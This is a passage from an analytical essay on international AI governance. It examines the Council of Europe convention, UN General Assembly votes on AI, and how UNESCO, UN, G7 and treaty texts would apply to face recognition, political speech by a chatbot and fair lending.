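Ratifying the convention takes more than signing it, and only the EU has done so. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is a large majority, but more than a quarter of those voting did not support the treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May 2026. By then the AI Act had been law for nearly two years, so the treaty adds less to the EU's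 obligations than it would to any other signatory's. The EU made the politically difficult decision to regulate AI when it passed that law, so the law is better evidence of its values than the ratification.

The treaty does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify. The treaty would then take effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if all four had ratified on 23 October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

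### What the American signature means now

The United States signed on 5 September 2024, under President Biden. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should and should not use AI, and it also saw the treaty as a tool in its rivalry with China. An official could easily have held both aims. The first suggests that shared values played a part, and the second suggests that seeking an advantage over China did too.

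The Dutch database still lists the US signature, but no ratification and no declaration about private companies. The signature obliges the Trump administration to do very little. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The Bush administration gave such notice in 2002 about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which the United States had signed under President Clinton. A government that has lost interest in a treaty can also leave its signature in place and do nothing more, so the remaining signature is not evidence that the current administration supports the treaty.

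American negotiators designed their position on the convention around Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. If the United States ratified today, it would have to show that measures other than the order met the convention's obligations on federal agencies and their contractors. For companies acting on their own account, it could choose "other appropriate measures" instead of applying those obligations, so ratification might require little of the American developers whose models people use around the world.

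Canada and Japan signed the treaty on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration, and ten of the 20 signatory states have signed since he returned to office, so their support evidently did not depend on his. But Canada and Japan had backed the American demand for flexibility over private companies, and the treaty still contains the exceptions that negotiators made to secure US participation.

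## Recorded votes and refusals since 2024

Four months after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution without a vote, its disarmament committee voted on a text about military AI. Governments have voted on AI several times since. The 165 yes votes for that first military text are better evidence of support than an adoption by all 193 members in which most delegations did nothing.

The Assembly sends most drafts to one of its six main committees first. Every member state sits on every committee, so a committee vote is a good guide to how the full Assembly will vote a few weeks later. The First Committee deals with disarmament, the Second with economic matters and the Third with human rights.

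| Date | Subject | Yes | No | Abstained | Notable voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (First Committee; the Assembly adopted the text in December) | Military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | No: North Korea, Russia. Abstained: Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
| December 2025 | Military AI, second resolution | 167 | 5 | 5 | — |
| December 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118 | 9 | 44 | No: France, Israel, North Korea and Russia, among others |
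| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the AI Panel | 117 | 2 | 2 | No: Paraguay, United States. Abstained: Tunisia, Ukraine |
| 24 November 2026 (Second Committee) | Russian draft on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue | 79 | 57 | 42 | Yes: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Mexico. No: Canada, Japan, Norway, United Kingdom, United States. Abstained: Zambia |

### Military AI and nuclear command

The first text on military AI required very little, judging by the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. States would look into the opportunities and risks of military AI and voluntarily share good practices with developing countries. The Secretary-General would collect governments' views, mainly on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The 165 governments that voted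 yes agreed that military AI deserves discussion, which is compatible with almost any opinion about what armies should do with it.

Russia's opposition seems to be at least partly about substance. In November 2026, 72news.ru, a Russian news site, reported that Russia's UN ambassador saw no reason for more restrictions on military AI. It also reported that UN talks on regulating AI weapons would not take place until 2028. Large majorities of governments have voted to study the subject, but governments have not yet agreed on a rule.

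The vote on the risks of building AI into systems for commanding nuclear forces was much less lopsided, with 53 of the 171 participating states voting no or abstaining. According to the United Nations summary, the nine opponents included nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea and Russia) and states without nuclear weapons (Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic).

Few AI principles, if any, seem to have wider support than the principle that a computer should not decide to start a nuclear war. In 2022 France promised, in a joint paper with the United Kingdom and the United States, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. France probably voted as it did in 2025 because it did not want an Assembly in which most members have no nuclear weapons to comment on how it commands its own. The vote almost certainly does not mean that France wants to hand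 those decisions to a machine. Russia, which was on the other side of the war in Ukraine, may have had the same reason for voting the same way.

### The AI Panel and the American objection

The AI Panel and the Global Dialogue originated in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that the Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Just before the adoption, Russia protested and proposed an amendment stating that the UN should not intervene in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and members agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. They then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

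In August 2025 the Assembly created the two bodies, again without a vote. Neither can make rules. The AI Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They present it at the Global Dialogue, a meeting for all member states that is also open to companies, researchers and civil society, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains.

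Governments welcomed the bodies for different reasons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the Panel's scientific independence and the effects of AI on human rights. Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, wanted a fair share of the benefits of AI and a full part in deciding how to govern it. Iraq's delegate added that the Group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had compromised its priorities. This sounds more like bargaining than like agreement that already existed, though the Group may well have believed in the result too.

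Six months later, the Secretary-General asked the Assembly to appoint the 40 people he had chosen for the AI Panel. The United States requested a recorded vote, and only it and Paraguay voted no. The US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

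A change of government does not explain this, because President Trump had already been in office for seven months when the Assembly created the bodies. The American delegation was also willing to vote alone, and at the same August meeting it cast the only vote against a resolution on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. About a month later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

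The administration may have changed its mind in between, or disliked the way the Secretary-General set up the Panel. But it may also have objected all along and decided in August that a resolution about terms of reference was not worth opposing. A list of the states that supported the AI Panel in the autumn of 2025 would have included the United States and badly misrepresented its government's position.

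According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026), the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, gave several reasons. She complained that the UN had chosen the experts in an opaque way. She also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments could influence, because those governments wanted to impose their vision of controlled, surveilled societies. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, in effect answered the first point when he said he had picked the members from more than 2,600 candidates after UNESCO and two other UN bodies had reviewed them.

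The point about surveillance appeals to a moral value that America's allies in Europe and Asia would say they share. Yet those allies voted for the Panel alongside Russia and China, so they evidently did not think that a yearly report by 40 scientists would lead to a surveillance society. Their disagreement with Washington was about what the UN might do with its new bodies, and perhaps about how much a government should let any outside body influence its AI policy.

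Ukraine abstained, but its delegate supported the Panel. His "serious reservations" were about one of the 40 names, the expert Russia had nominated, who he said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank.

The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) described the vote as overwhelming. It was overwhelming among the states that voted, but 72 of the 193 members neither voted nor abstained. Some may have had no delegate in the room, and others may have lost their vote over unpaid UN dues. If the United States had said nothing, the official record would have shown an appointment by the whole Assembly, with no sign that more than a third of its members took no part.

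### The Russian draft of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on "supporting the functioning" of the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-authored it. The Russian news site nakanune.ru (2026) named Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the 79 states that voted for it. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

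Most public descriptions of the text come from Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, who called it deliberately free of politics. The text has 13 paragraphs and excludes military uses of AI. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the sponsors oppose a few countries and corporations monopolising AI and want developing countries to have more access to it. Life.ru (2026), a Russian tabloid, adds that they also want to preserve linguistic and cultural diversity.

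The newspaper Kommersant (2026) quotes another provision of the Russian draft, which calls for respect, protection and promotion of people's rights and freedoms at every stage of an AI system's life. This matches a sentence in paragraph 5 of the March 2024 resolution, which the United States wrote and many of the governments that voted against the Russian draft had sponsored. The Russian draft's co-sponsors included North Korea, whose leaders a UN commission of inquiry accused of crimes against humanity in 2014.

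A country's vote on a resolution does not show its position on every sentence in the text. North Korea voted for the resolution, which supports human rights in AI, and Norway voted against it, but nobody concludes from this that North Korea supports those rights or that Norway opposes them. The 57 opponents must have had other reasons for voting no.

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's own press release, summarises what they told the committee:

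- The United States thought that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text did not have consensus. This was true, but partly because the United Kingdom had voted against it.

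None of these objections concerns human rights. The American objection comes closest to addressing the draft's content. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) wrote that Western countries especially disliked the principles on the open exchange of technology, so the American delegate may have had those in mind.

Chumakov dismissed the objections as pretexts for delaying decisions on technology transfer and help for poorer countries. He may be partly right. Diplomats sometimes give procedural reasons because their real ones would be embarrassing, and a government whose companies lead in AI has an obvious motive to resist a resolution against monopolies.

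But his theory doesn't fit all the evidence. In July 2024 the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution that contained much of the same material on digital divides and technology transfer. Zambia, which has no lead in AI to protect, abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured funding for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked the committee to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies, a concern similar to the procedural worries of the states that voted no.

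Who sponsored the draft probably mattered a lot. Four of the five sponsors (Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea) had voted against the first military AI text or abstained on it, and Russia was at war with Ukraine. A European government that supported the draft would have given Russia a diplomatic success in return for human rights language that was already in the 2024 resolution.

Chumakov also claimed that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments. The 79 yes votes were a majority of the 136 votes for or against, which is all the rules require. However, 99 states withheld their support, with 57 voting no and 42 abstaining. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, which would widen the gap, but it reports the same number for a vote on trade and may have repeated that figure by mistake.

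By 2026, Russia and the United States had almost swapped the positions they took on the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Russia had wanted to keep the UN out of domestic matters, while the Biden administration accepted the Compact, which promised an AI panel and a dialogue. In 2026 the American delegate objected to the AI Panel "with sovereignty in mind", and Russia sponsored a resolution supporting it. The American change may partly reflect different convictions, since voters had elected a new president. Russia still had the same president, and its government is unlikely to have revised its moral views on AI in two years. More likely, it saw a chance to win support among developing countries while the United States was isolated.

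### One request for a vote

The United States was using a right that every member has, and governments now use it much more often, on all sorts of subjects. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted 39 resolutions from the Second Committee and voted on only eight of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*. In late November 2026 the committee approved 25 drafts in two batches and voted on 21 of them. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) describes the first batch, in which nine of twelve drafts went to a vote. The second included the Russian text on AI. The two batches are only part of a session, but the difference is large.

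Governments surely don't disagree that much more about economic development than they did two years ago. In the second batch, a draft on sand and dust storms passed by 179 votes to 3, with one abstention. The United States said it could not support the text because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran. In an earlier year, the same resolution might have passed without a vote, even if governments had agreed about dust storms no more than they do now.

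A resolution closer to AI had a similar history. The committee approved its annual text on information technology for development without a vote in November 2024, in the session covered by the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) shows that the committee approved the next version a year later by 174 votes to 2, with Argentina and the United States voting no and one abstention. Almost every government that took part still supported the text, so the fact that a vote took place does not show that the consensus had collapsed.

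The other committees show the same pattern. In 2025 the First Committee voted on 49 of its 63 texts. Delegations requested 160 votes in total, because they can also request votes on single paragraphs. That December, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, the Assembly adopted 20 Third Committee resolutions by recorded vote before a procedural dispute forced it to postpone the rest. The EU said that almost all Third Committee texts that used to pass by consensus had gone to a vote.

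Whether the Assembly adopts a text by consensus therefore depends on whether its most reluctant member will let it pass without a vote, and reveals much less about the views of the other 192. The absence of a vote in 2024 was never good evidence of deep agreement on AI, so a handful of votes against in 2026 is not good evidence that a global consensus has broken down. The number of states voting each way and the reasons they give are better evidence of how far they agree.

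### Summit statements

Governments have also issued joint statements at a series of AI summits outside the UN. The summits have no voting procedure. Each government decides whether to sign a statement, so a government that stays silent is not counted as a supporter.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. A list of signatories does not show that Britain objected at least partly because the text had too little in it, while Vance was worried about governments doing too much.

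A year later, more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, this time including both the United States and China. The United States endorsed it within two weeks of voting against the AI Panel. The New Delhi text was general and its initiatives were voluntary, so the United States could support it without accepting any role for an international body in its policy. In New York it had objected to the UN's role, and the two decisions are consistent if that was its main concern.

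Members of the International Monetary Fund accepted a common description of the risks of artificial intelligence but apparently could not agree on what to call it. In October 2026 the United States pressed them to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, according to Reuters' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*. The final statement mentions "advanced intelligence technologies" and does not refer to "artificial intelligence". The Saudi finance minister, who chaired the meeting, said that all members had agreed to the language.

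### Values, institutions and power

The broadest dispute at the UN is over who should govern AI. CNews reported that at the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, while China asked for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

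In November, Fu asked the Council to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned against technological barriers and overly broad ideas of national security, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news (2026). The warning continued his 2024 complaint about American export controls.

Each position suits the country that holds it. The leader in a technology has the most to lose from shared control, and a rival under export restrictions would benefit most from rules against them. Both governments may be sincere, but they would probably give much the same speeches if each cared only about its own advantage.

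These disputes involve values as well as power. The Group of 77 wants developing countries to help shape the rules for AI, and many people would call that a demand for justice. The American delegate appealed to self-government when she said that her country would not give up authority over AI to bodies that dictatorships could influence. Both are recognisable moral ideas, and they conflict. The conflict is relevant to an AI developer deciding how widely to share its models, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it about how a model should answer a question about religion or family.

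Disputes about institutions can also hide agreement about values. Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026) reports that in the Third Committee in November 2026, the United States abstained on resolutions it has traditionally supported, which criticised human rights in North Korea and Myanmar, because they referred to the International Criminal Court. The abstentions reflected US opposition to the court, which could investigate American and Israeli officials, rather than approval of North Korean prison camps.

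Some of the committee's other votes concerned values much more directly. Egypt tried to remove "sexual orientation and gender identity" from a resolution on extrajudicial executions. The United States wanted to add "in accordance with national laws" after references to sexual and reproductive rights in texts on trafficking and on violence against women and girls. Members rejected these amendments and adopted the resolutions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for the language that the amendments would have weakened, but the amendments themselves leave little doubt about what Egypt and the United States wanted.

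A vote on an amendment is informative because its outcome changes only the disputed phrase, not the resolution's sponsor or the institution. Five years after UNESCO's negotiators settled for "any other grounds", governments were still disputing the words that UNESCO had left out.

A separate vote on the human rights sentence in Russia's AI draft would have been more useful than the vote on the whole text. Most of the 57 opponents would presumably have supported the sentence, since so many of them had sponsored it in 2024. Russia and North Korea would have supported it too. The result would have looked like a consensus, even though these governments disagree about nearly everything the sentence might require.

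## What the four texts say when applied to the same decisions

Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have accepted all of these texts. They belonged to UNESCO when it adopted its Recommendation, let both General Assembly resolutions pass, helped to write the G7 code and signed the Council of Europe (2024) convention. If the texts contain shared values that could guide AI systems, an official or engineer in one of these countries who faces a difficult decision should be able to find an answer in the relevant clauses, or at least rule some answers out.

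The table compares the texts on six matters and counts the two resolutions as one text. "Named" means that a text uses a value word without explaining it, "defined" means that it explains the word, and "action" means that it sets out something specific that governments or companies should do. Only the convention's actions will be legally binding, and only after it enters into force.

| Matter | Recommendation (2021) | Resolutions (2024) | Hiroshima code (2023) | Convention (2024) |
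|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Action: assess public systems and prohibit uses that violate human rights obligations | Action: stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Action: test for threats to human rights and publish details | Action: keep AI consistent with existing human rights obligations |
| Human oversight | Defined. Action: a human makes the final decision in matters of life and death | Named, with human review as an example | No mention | Action: some form of oversight, not necessarily human review of each decision |
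| Transparency | Defined. Action: give people reasons for decisions that affect their rights | Action: notify people of automated decisions and explain them | Action: publish a report on each significant new model | Action: help people identify AI content and contest decisions |
| Fairness | Named. Action: reduce biased outcomes and offer a remedy | Action: counter discrimination and bias | Named. Action: test for harmful bias | Named. Action: respect equality law and work to overcome inequalities |
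| Surveillance | Action: no AI for mass surveillance, a term without a definition | No mention | No mention | Named in the preamble |
| Development and sovereignty | Sovereignty defined, for data, as a state's power to regulate what is in its territory. Action: share benefits with poorer countries | Action: provide funding, training and technology in line with national priorities | Action: give priority to AI for climate, health and education | Development named in the preamble. National security exempt |

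Eighteen of the 24 cells contain an action, so the texts do more than name values. But actions under the same heading can be largely unrelated. In the Recommendation and the convention, transparency is mainly for the person a decision affects. A woman who loses a welfare payment should be able to find out why and contest the decision. In the G7's code, transparency means publishing a report on a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. A company could publish such a report while the welfare office that uses its model tells her nothing, and the office could explain every decision even if the company published nothing.

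Even the two texts that focus most on the affected person set different standards. Under paragraph 40 of the Recommendation, any decision with serious or lasting effects should come with a meaningful explanation. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, explanations are subject to technical feasibility, and governments should weigh openness against trade secrets and national security. A bank whose model is too complex for anyone to explain might therefore meet the convention's standard but not UNESCO's.

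### Live face recognition across a capital

Suppose a government wants police cameras throughout its capital to compare every passing face with a watch list of 2,000 wanted people. The software alerts an officer when it finds a match and deletes all other faces within a second.

The most relevant clause is the sentence against mass surveillance in paragraph 26 of the Recommendation. On an ordinary reading, it rules out the cameras, because they would examine everyone in the city. The interior minister could reply that the police are watching for 2,000 suspects and keep nothing about anyone else. This reply is not obviously wrong, because UNESCO's members did not define mass surveillance. The ordinary reading still seems better, since the software has to measure everyone's face to find the few that match.

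If the minister won that argument, the system would still have to be proportionate to a legitimate aim under other parts of the Recommendation. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should prohibit a system that would violate their human rights obligations, and under paragraph 62, independent bodies should monitor systems that the police acquire. Governments could apply these sensible conditions and still reach opposite answers. Suppose the cameras scanned five million faces a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000. They would flag 500 innocent people daily. If the police also caught ten wanted people a day, officials could disagree about whether the system was proportionate, and nobody could show from the text that either side had misread it.

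Under the American-drafted UN General Assembly resolution, the test is whether AI is impossible to operate lawfully or creates undue risks, which is loose enough to permit either answer. The Chinese-drafted resolution refers to human rights only in general terms. The G7 code has no clause on surveillance, and it may not cover the maker of a face-matching program because it is for developers of the most advanced models.

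The convention's rules on risk assessment, safeguards and complaints would require more work from the government, unless national security was at stake, but the government would still make the decision. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each party decides how to balance the competing interests and may take account of the particular features of law enforcement.

Two signatories have chosen differently. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. A permanent system across a whole capital would almost certainly break that law. Britain had no such prohibition when it signed the convention in 2024. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because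 officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras. But the court did not find the use disproportionate, and the police could fix the discretion problem by writing better rules.

Human rights law, which all four texts invoke, rules out some uses of these cameras. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro. The police had apparently used face recognition to identify and find him. The judgment helps peaceful demonstrators, but it does not settle whether a city may install the cameras to look for murderers.

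### Arguments against a ruling party

A company offers an AI assistant worldwide. In a country where criticising the ruling party is a crime, a user asks the assistant for the best arguments against that party. The company has to decide whether the assistant should answer.

The strongest case for answering comes from the Recommendation. Under paragraph 113, UNESCO's members should ensure that users have access to a diversity of viewpoints and that companies respect freedom of expression in "automated content generation", which plainly covers a chatbot. The Recommendation goes further in paragraph 20, where it opposes any restriction on the range of opinions and expressions during the life of an AI system.

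The ruling party could rely on paragraph 120, which covers companies that export AI systems from countries with ethical standards for AI to countries without such standards. Under it, these companies should keep to their home country's standards but also respect the "domestic legislation, standards and practices" of the country they export to. An official could quote this to the company along with the article of the criminal code.

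The company would have a good reply, because the same sentence requires respect for international law, and paragraph 11 requires any limit on a human right to be necessary and proportionate. A ban on criticising the ruling party would hardly pass that test. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that governments should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration. The Recommendation as a whole therefore supports answering the user. But some governments have never joined that treaty (China signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it), and they could dispute that international law protects the user.

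The Recommendation is clearer on the smaller question of whether to give users reasons. Paragraph 113 also calls for platforms to promptly tell users why they removed content or treated it differently. Applied to a chatbot, this would mean that an assistant that refuses for legal reasons should say so rather than pretend that there are no arguments against the party.

In paragraph 5 of the first resolution, the UN General Assembly affirmed that the rights people have offline "must also be protected online", including when they use AI. A human rights lawyer would take this to protect the user, because international law gives people a right to criticise their rulers anywhere. The ruling party could reply that nobody in the country may publish such arguments offline, so nobody may ask a chatbot for them either. China evidently saw no conflict between the resolution and its own rules for generative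 AI, since it co-sponsored the resolution seven months after those rules took effect. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power.

The G7's code also supports both answers. Developers should respect democracy and human rights, which is a reason to help the user, and they should "comply with applicable legal frameworks", which is a reason to refuse. That phrase comes at the end of an action on personal data and intellectual property, so the G7 may have meant only laws on those subjects. The code does not rank democracy against local law.

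The convention in effect gives no guidance for this user, though one would expect it to be the most useful text here because its parties must seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Under Article 5, each party protects "its" democratic processes. A government that imprisons its critics is unlikely to join, and the article does not require other parties to protect debate in that country. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the article also leaves existing standards on free expression unchanged.

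The company could also answer with a warning about the legal danger, delete the conversation so that the police cannot use it as evidence, or leave the country. Some of these options may be wiser than simply answering or refusing. The texts' general language on privacy would support deleting the conversation, but it doesn't help with the rest of the choice.

### Equal approvals or equal errors in lending

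A bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. Of 100 applicants from group A, 80 would repay, compared with 50 of 100 from group B. In both groups, the model approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who would repay | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
| Approved among those who would default | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
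| Approved in total | 76 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The error rates are equal, but group A's approval rate is 21 percentage points higher. To raise group B's approvals to 76, the bank would have to lend to 21 more people. Only five of the people it rejected in group B would repay, so at least 16 of the 21 would default. Equalising approvals would therefore make the error rates unequal, because the bank would approve at least 26 of the 50 people in group B who would default, or 52 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in group A.

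A more accurate model would not remove the conflict. If a model approves the same share *t* of those who would repay and the same share *f* of those who would default in both groups, the gap in approval rates is (*t* − *f*) multiplied by the difference between the groups' repayment rates. Here that is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model cannot distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. A perfect model, with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, would widen the gap to 30 percentage points.

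There is a moral argument for both options. With equal error rates, a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan whichever group she belongs to. Supporters of equal approvals can argue that group B may default more often because past discrimination left its members with lower wages and less secure jobs. Lending according to present repayment rates would then help to keep them poor, though lending to people who cannot repay also harms them.

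Under paragraph 29 of the Recommendation, developers should avoid "reinforcing or perpetuating discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes". The UN General Assembly used the same phrase in paragraph 6(h) of its first resolution. This doesn't show that the two bodies agree about fairness, because the phrase permits opposite answers. A supporter of equal approvals will stress "perpetuating" and "outcomes", while a supporter of equal errors will stress "discriminatory", because equal approvals would require the bank to apply a lower standard to one group. The General Assembly's second resolution encourages states to take proactive measures against algorithmic bias, but this doesn't settle the dispute, since both sides claim to be fighting bias. Under the G7 code, developers should look for "harmful" bias, though the code applies only if the bank's model is advanced enough.

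The convention comes closest to favouring one approach. Under Article 10, parties commit to maintain or adopt measures to overcome inequalities and achieve "fair, just and equitable outcomes". The Council of Europe's explanatory report mentions creditworthiness decisions among the uses of AI that governments should consider, and it says that banning unequal treatment is not enough. This favours equal approvals, or at least some attempt to narrow the gap. However, parties promise this only in line with their domestic and international obligations, which differ. American law forbids lenders to consider race in loan decisions, with limited exceptions. Canadian law allows organisations to set up special programmes to reduce a group's disadvantages. Both governments signed the convention, which does not require either to change its law.

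### Contested concepts and deliberate ambiguity

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie asked why people keep arguing about words such as "democracy", "art" and "social justice" when no dictionary or experiment could settle the matter. He thought that people use each of these words to praise an achievement with several parts, and that reasonable people rank the parts differently. One person calls a country democratic mainly because its citizens can vote a government out. Another cares more about whether anyone can rise to high office, and a third about how far ordinary people take part in politics. Each knows that the others use the word differently and has reasons for defending her own use.

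People admire fair institutions for treating individuals alike, giving groups similar results and repairing old injustices, but a bank cannot fully do all three when it lends. Two governments can therefore both sincerely call for fairness and still give the bank opposite instructions.

In Gallie's view, people in such a dispute are still arguing about the same concept if they all accept the authority of an original *exemplar*, an example that each side claims to follow best. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights could serve as one for human rights. The UNESCO, UN General Assembly and Council of Europe texts all cite it in their preambles. This gives some support to the claim of shared values, because governments that disagree about what the Declaration means have more in common than governments that do not recognise it. It is harder to think of an exemplar for "trustworthy AI".

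Diplomats also choose unclear words on purpose. In November 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the English version has no "the" before "territories", Israel could argue that it did not have to leave all of them. Arab governments could rely on the French version, which can mean all the territories. A clearer sentence would probably not have passed, and governments have argued about the meaning of this one ever since.

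An ambiguous phrase of this kind is different evidence about values from a contested concept. Negotiators usually settle on an ambiguous phrase because they know they disagree, whereas people who share the word "fairness" may not discover how much they disagree until they have to decide about a loan. The clearest case in the four texts is UNESCO's "any other grounds", which let delegates avoid naming sexual orientation.

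Vagueness does not always have this cause. The Council of Europe's explanatory report acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of "democratic institutions and processes", but it says the convention's principles are general because governments must apply them in rapidly changing circumstances. This is reasonable, since a treaty that described the AI systems of 2024 in detail would already be out of date. The treaty's exclusions and exemptions are harder to explain in this way. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* called them "necessary to satisfy multiple nations", which fits what is known of the negotiations.

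Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, applied Gallie's idea to AI in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Reviewers had noticed that the many sets of AI principles published by then resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt warned against celebrating this consensus because it hid deep political and moral disagreement. He argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a long professional history, tested ways of applying principles, and legal accountability when they fail. AI developers had none of these to the same degree.

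Part of his argument is out of date because, for example, the EU's AI Act now makes some developers legally accountable. He was also writing two years before the Recommendation, so he wasn't assessing it. His point about aims holds up better. A doctor who is unsure what a principle requires can at least ask what would be best for the patient, whereas the bank's engineer has to consider shareholders, applicants in both groups and a government, and they want different things.

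Later comparisons of AI principles still find a lot of overlap. In *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues identified at least 17 recurring principles across 200 guidelines and policies. Habuka and Socol de la Osa called the wider G7 framework a promising signal of international alignment. These findings are compatible with the results of the three decisions, because a count showing that most texts contain "fairness" cannot show whether two of them would lead the bank to the same decision.

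### Later details and present limits

A defender of the four texts could object that these decisions are an unfair test. Constitutions also contain general principles, and they aren't empty just because courts and legislatures have to work out the details. The governments that wrote these texts also expected details to be worked out later. In paragraph 64 of the Recommendation, UNESCO's members called for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". The G7 described its code as a living document and encouraged developers to help write technical standards. Parties to the convention can add further agreements to it and recommend how to interpret it.

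Most law does develop this way, but a country usually has one highest court that can decide what equality means for everyone there. The AI texts mostly leave the details to each government, so later decisions in Brussels and Beijing could differ and still be consistent with the same sentence. Technical standards would help more with measurement than with values. Engineers from every country could agree on how to calculate the bank's error rates and still disagree about whether to equalise them. And if governments have yet to decide what a value requires, they had not agreed on its requirements when they agreed on its name in 2021 or 2024.

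The texts already rule some things out. The Recommendation has clauses on surveillance, social scoring, legal personality and life-and-death decisions, and the first resolution has one on unlawful systems. Under the Recommendation, nobody should use AI where the damage to the environment would be disproportionate, either. Under the code, developers should not build or release advanced systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or promote criminal misuse. Parties to the convention may not leave people without an effective way to complain when AI violates their human rights.

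They also settle an easier version of the lending case. If the bank rejected all 100 applicants in group B because of their race, including the 50 who would repay, its conduct would be incompatible with the Recommendation, both resolutions and the convention. Governments that disagree about approval rates would readily agree on this. This is a real moral agreement that many governments would have rejected a century ago, but few designers today need help with such a case.

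Paragraph 123 of the Recommendation, in the chapter on health, allows AI to assist doctors but says humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. If an AI system became clearly better than doctors at choosing treatments, some patients and health ministries would want to let it decide, but a hospital following the Recommendation would still have to leave the decision to a human. The resolutions, the code and the convention contain no such rule, and the Recommendation is voluntary.

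## What signatures on human rights treaties have predicted

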